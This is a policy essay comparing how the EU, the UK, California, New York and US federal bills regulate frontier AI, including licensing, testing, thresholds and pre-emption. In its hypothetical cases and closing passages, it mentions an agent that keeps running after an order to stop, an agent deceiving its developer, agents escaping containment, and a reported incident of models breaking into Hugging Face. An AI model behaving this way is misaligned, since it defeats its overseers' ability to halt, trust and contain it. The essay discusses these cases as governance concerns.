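One objection to the premise that some risks trigger no existing legal powers is that regulators have not tried all the powers they have. For example, nobody has tested Britain's health and safety law against a badly contained model. Export law has already affected access to models before any disaster. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. But export controls depend on a transfer to foreigners, so they offer little against an agent that escapes inside its developer's own network, and some of the gap remains.

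Coordination would not give Ofcom any power over an AI laboratory, just as it gave Hamlet's food inspectors no power over fire exits. Critics can answer that governments get a lot done without legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests unreleased models because the companies let it. However, the government had to negotiate to "retain access", in Narayan's words, which suggests that it could have lost that access. A legislature can also fill gaps by giving one existing body residual authority, as Brazil's bills would, but that requires a new legal power, which coordination alone cannot create.

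The premise about irreversible harm is the most important of the four. The practical objection to it is that a regulator can't act in advance without knowing which models are dangerous. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the necessary tests do not exist yet, because nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe.

Suppose a regulator runs an imperfect test on 1,000 new models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, so it catches nine dangerous models, misses one, and wrongly flags 99 safe ones. If a flag leads to two more weeks of testing, stopping nine possible catastrophes justifies delaying 99 safe models. If it leads to a permanent ban, the false alarms do much more harm. Weak tests are therefore a good reason to make early intervention temporary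 and open to appeal, but not to wait for the harm.

If all four premises are true, somebody needs a new power, but it need not be a new body. A legislature could add the power to an old statute, as Britain may do for AI agents through its cybersecurity bill, or put a specialist office inside an existing regulator, as New York has done.

### The case for narrow mandates

A regulator that is allowed to act against "catastrophic risk" has to decide what counts as one, and it may decide differently next year. A narrow mandate lets companies know the rules in advance and gives courts a definite standard for reviewing the regulator's decisions.

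Recent American practice gives this worry some support. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. In August 2026 five Democratic senators complained that the government's oversight was unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). But the officials responsible for that oversight had no detailed statute on frontier models to work under. A dedicated law could restrain them more by setting standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. It could not easily protect the regulator from the president, because *Trump v. Slaughter* removed the main legal means of doing so.

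The second argument for existing bodies is that they know their fields. Taylor Owen, in his testimony on openparliament.ca, described risks to the health and financial systems as fundamentally different from those of consumer products, and noted that both systems already have regulators. A medical regulator knows how tired doctors use a diagnostic assistant, which a team of model testers probably does not. This is a strong reason to leave hospitals' use of AI to medical regulators, but a much weaker one when the fault is in a model that hospitals, banks and water companies all use. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, and a dozen sector regulators could hardly each recruit a team like that.

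Dividing the work also leads to inconsistent decisions. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, describes a GDPR case in which the Irish authority initially accepted that Meta could use its contract with users as the legal basis for personalised advertising. Other authorities objected, the EDPB overruled the Irish position, and Meta was fined €390 million. Zhou expects the EU's AI Office to avoid some of these problems because it alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. But if the AI Office makes a mistake or is too timid to act, no national authority can enforce those rules in its place.

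### How often regulation has delayed models

The third argument against new rules is that they delay access to useful models. Smith's figures for Britain and the EU come from GovAI's study, which Figueiredo (2026) reported in June in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. The researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared each release in the EU and the UK with the American one and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay.

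| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait reported for the model ranked most capable at the time | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

The study found 68 delays and non-releases. This total seems to count a model twice if it was held back in both markets, since 11 per cent of 375 (about 41) and 7 per cent (about 26) add up to roughly 68. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, above all data protection law on training with personal data. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

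These figures are evidence against the idea that keeping the old mandates avoids delays to model releases. The main obstacle was privacy law, which predates generative AI and applies very broadly. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, though its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight years studied and were not yet enforceable. The UK had fewer delays than the EU under broadly similar privacy law, and the researchers think this was because the EU enforced its law more aggressively and issued guidance more slowly. Delays became rarer over time, and the study found none for public releases in the first five months of 2026.

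The study relies on public sources, which often give only the company's own explanation for a delay, and a company that is late for commercial reasons may prefer to blame a regulator. The study also cannot show how long a licensing scheme would delay a release, because neither market had one. Opponents of licensing may well be right that it would cause delays, but they need other evidence.

### The EU's rules and the AI Office

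The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users. Systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety and security, so the Commission can act even if a case involves no personal data, no misled customer and no particular type of service.

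The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Its main duties are then to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice lists four risks that developers should always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

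Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and get access to a model to test it, using its own staff or outside experts. If the Office finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

The Act lets a developer put a model on the market without a licence, and the Office then has to find any problem itself. The Office's power over models used only inside a company is also uncertain because of the Act's research exemption. The Commission's strongest remedy, removing a model from the EU market, has little effect on a developer that sells nothing there.

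### California and New York

American states began with disclosure. After the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

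Under California's SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own safety framework, and the state doesn't have to show, as the FTC would, that the broken promise mattered to customers. But the developer writes the framework, so it can meet that duty by following a weak one.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that both states' laws generally define a reportable incident as one involving actual harm. A developer might therefore not have to report the theft of a dangerous model if nobody had been hurt yet.

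New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. It also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has a long history of examining companies and already enforces cybersecurity rules for the financial industry, but it has no comparable experience testing language models. The office can write rules and publish yearly reports, but the attorney general has to sue for penalties. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 expressly gives officials the power to block a release.

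The two laws resemble the EU's in their use of safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that frontier developers should implement and publish such frameworks. The disagreement is mainly about who checks them and what happens when a model fails.

### A tester without powers

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes the UK's approach as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than America's. The AI Security Institute can test any model that a developer agrees to share, without needing a trigger. It can check the same model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks before release.

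The Institute's lack of powers may even help, because engineers are likely to be more open with a tester who cannot fine their company. But a developer with alarming results has the strongest reason to keep outsiders away, so the arrangement is least reliable when testing matters most. A law could give the Institute a right of access and leave penalties to another body, which would keep some of the engineers' openness. Separately, the government is exploring whether British-made hardware could help outsiders verify developers' claims about their models, according to Narayan.

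### The federal bills

Three proposals to regulate advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ most in who tests a model and what the developer needs before releasing it.

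The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan released a summary of a revised version in November. Private auditors called independent verification organisations would assess the largest developers, and the revised version has no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. These limits address much of the worry about unlimited discretion.

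The July version would also have made these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Export authorities who wanted to stop a model on that ground would have had to leave the matter to the Secretary. A new mandate can therefore reduce the total power to act if legislators make it exclusive and set its threshold too high. Hashim (2026) similarly argues, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

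Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. It could also require human oversight of their development, which would in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft's emergency powers would start almost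 immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

Private auditors can build up expertise faster than a government office, which is why the Washington Examiner piece favours them, but the developer picks and pays them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. It also warns that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. Limited capacity could also undermine the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July version created the responsible official in a single line of its definitions, then gave that official 180 days to write the main rules. A regulator with full legal power and six employees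 would have the mandate but too few staff to enforce it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, technology leaders signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration's AI task force has since set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. The accord could produce audits well before any of the bills would, and an auditor hired by the company can examine internal models without arguing over whether a legal trigger has been met.

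However, an auditor's objection has no legal force, and a company can leave the accord without breaking the law. If it kept advertising its participation after leaving, the FTC could treat that as deception. Two weeks before the signing, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors were a promising idea but that only legislation could make them mandatory for every company.

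### Attempts to displace state laws

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In 2025 Republican senators tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how they made federal broadband money conditional on a state's compliance with the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a shorter version, the draft Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override the state laws on frontier developers. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal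 ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful overall.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* notes that states would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. By December, none of the three federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

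A single national rule would prevent contradictory requirements, much as the one-stop-shop does in Europe. But SB 53 and RAISE mostly require similar documents, so a developer can comply with both. Overriding them before the federal duties took effect would also be risky. If the SAFE AI Act had displaced state laws from the day it passed, developers might have had fewer duties for 18 months than they have today.

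### Three cases that separate the designs

Three cases make the differences easier to see. In the first, a developer is about to release a large model that can help someone make a biological weapon. In the second, an unreleased AI agent keeps running after being ordered to stop but injures nobody. In the third, a small company sells a toxin-designing model trained on protein sequences using 10^24 operations.

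| Design | Weapon-capable model before release | Agent inside the laboratory | Small toxin model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer must reduce the risk, and the Commission can remove the model from the market | Depends on the research exemption | Probably outside the rules, because it is not general-purpose |
| SB 53 and RAISE | The developer must publish its safety plans, but officials have no express power to block it | The developer need not report it, unless the agent deceived it in a way that increased catastrophic risk | Outside both laws |
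| UK AI Security Institute | Can test it if the developer agrees | Can investigate if the developer agrees | Can test it if the developer agrees |
| White House accord | An auditor can object | An auditor may find out | Nothing, unless the company has joined |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce can suspend it if the risk is imminent | The developer must report it, and Commerce can suspend internal use if the risk is imminent | Below the threshold |
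| MONITOR Act | Needs approval | Little, because approval concerns release | Depends on which models count as advanced |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Must meet government standards | Evaluators test the agent before internal use | Depends on which models count as frontier models |

The regulatory designs differ most in how they handle an agent that is still being tested in the laboratory. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for containment language in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A licence required only for release comes too late to prevent an escape during testing. An evaluator who already works inside the company is much more likely to notice one, but must be allowed to see the experiments that the company would least like to show.

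Size thresholds can also miss companies that are dangerous before they are large. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer had to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits only if it had revenue above $50 million and spent heavily on AI. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* criticises this kind of test for sparing well-funded developers with no revenue, such as Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence. Such a company would still have had to report critical incidents if it trained a large enough model, but it would not have had to have its precautions audited.

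The other problem is that training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 7 × 10^25 in 2027. The model would be just as dangerous but would fall below the American threshold. The regulator would then need to lower the threshold, but the July summary mentions only a power to raise it. The EU's approach is better because the Commission can adjust its threshold and designate individual models below it.

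Lowering a general threshold enough to cover the toxin model would also cover many harmless chatbots. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, avoided this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The toxin model would have been well above that threshold, but a chatbot of the same size would not have been covered.
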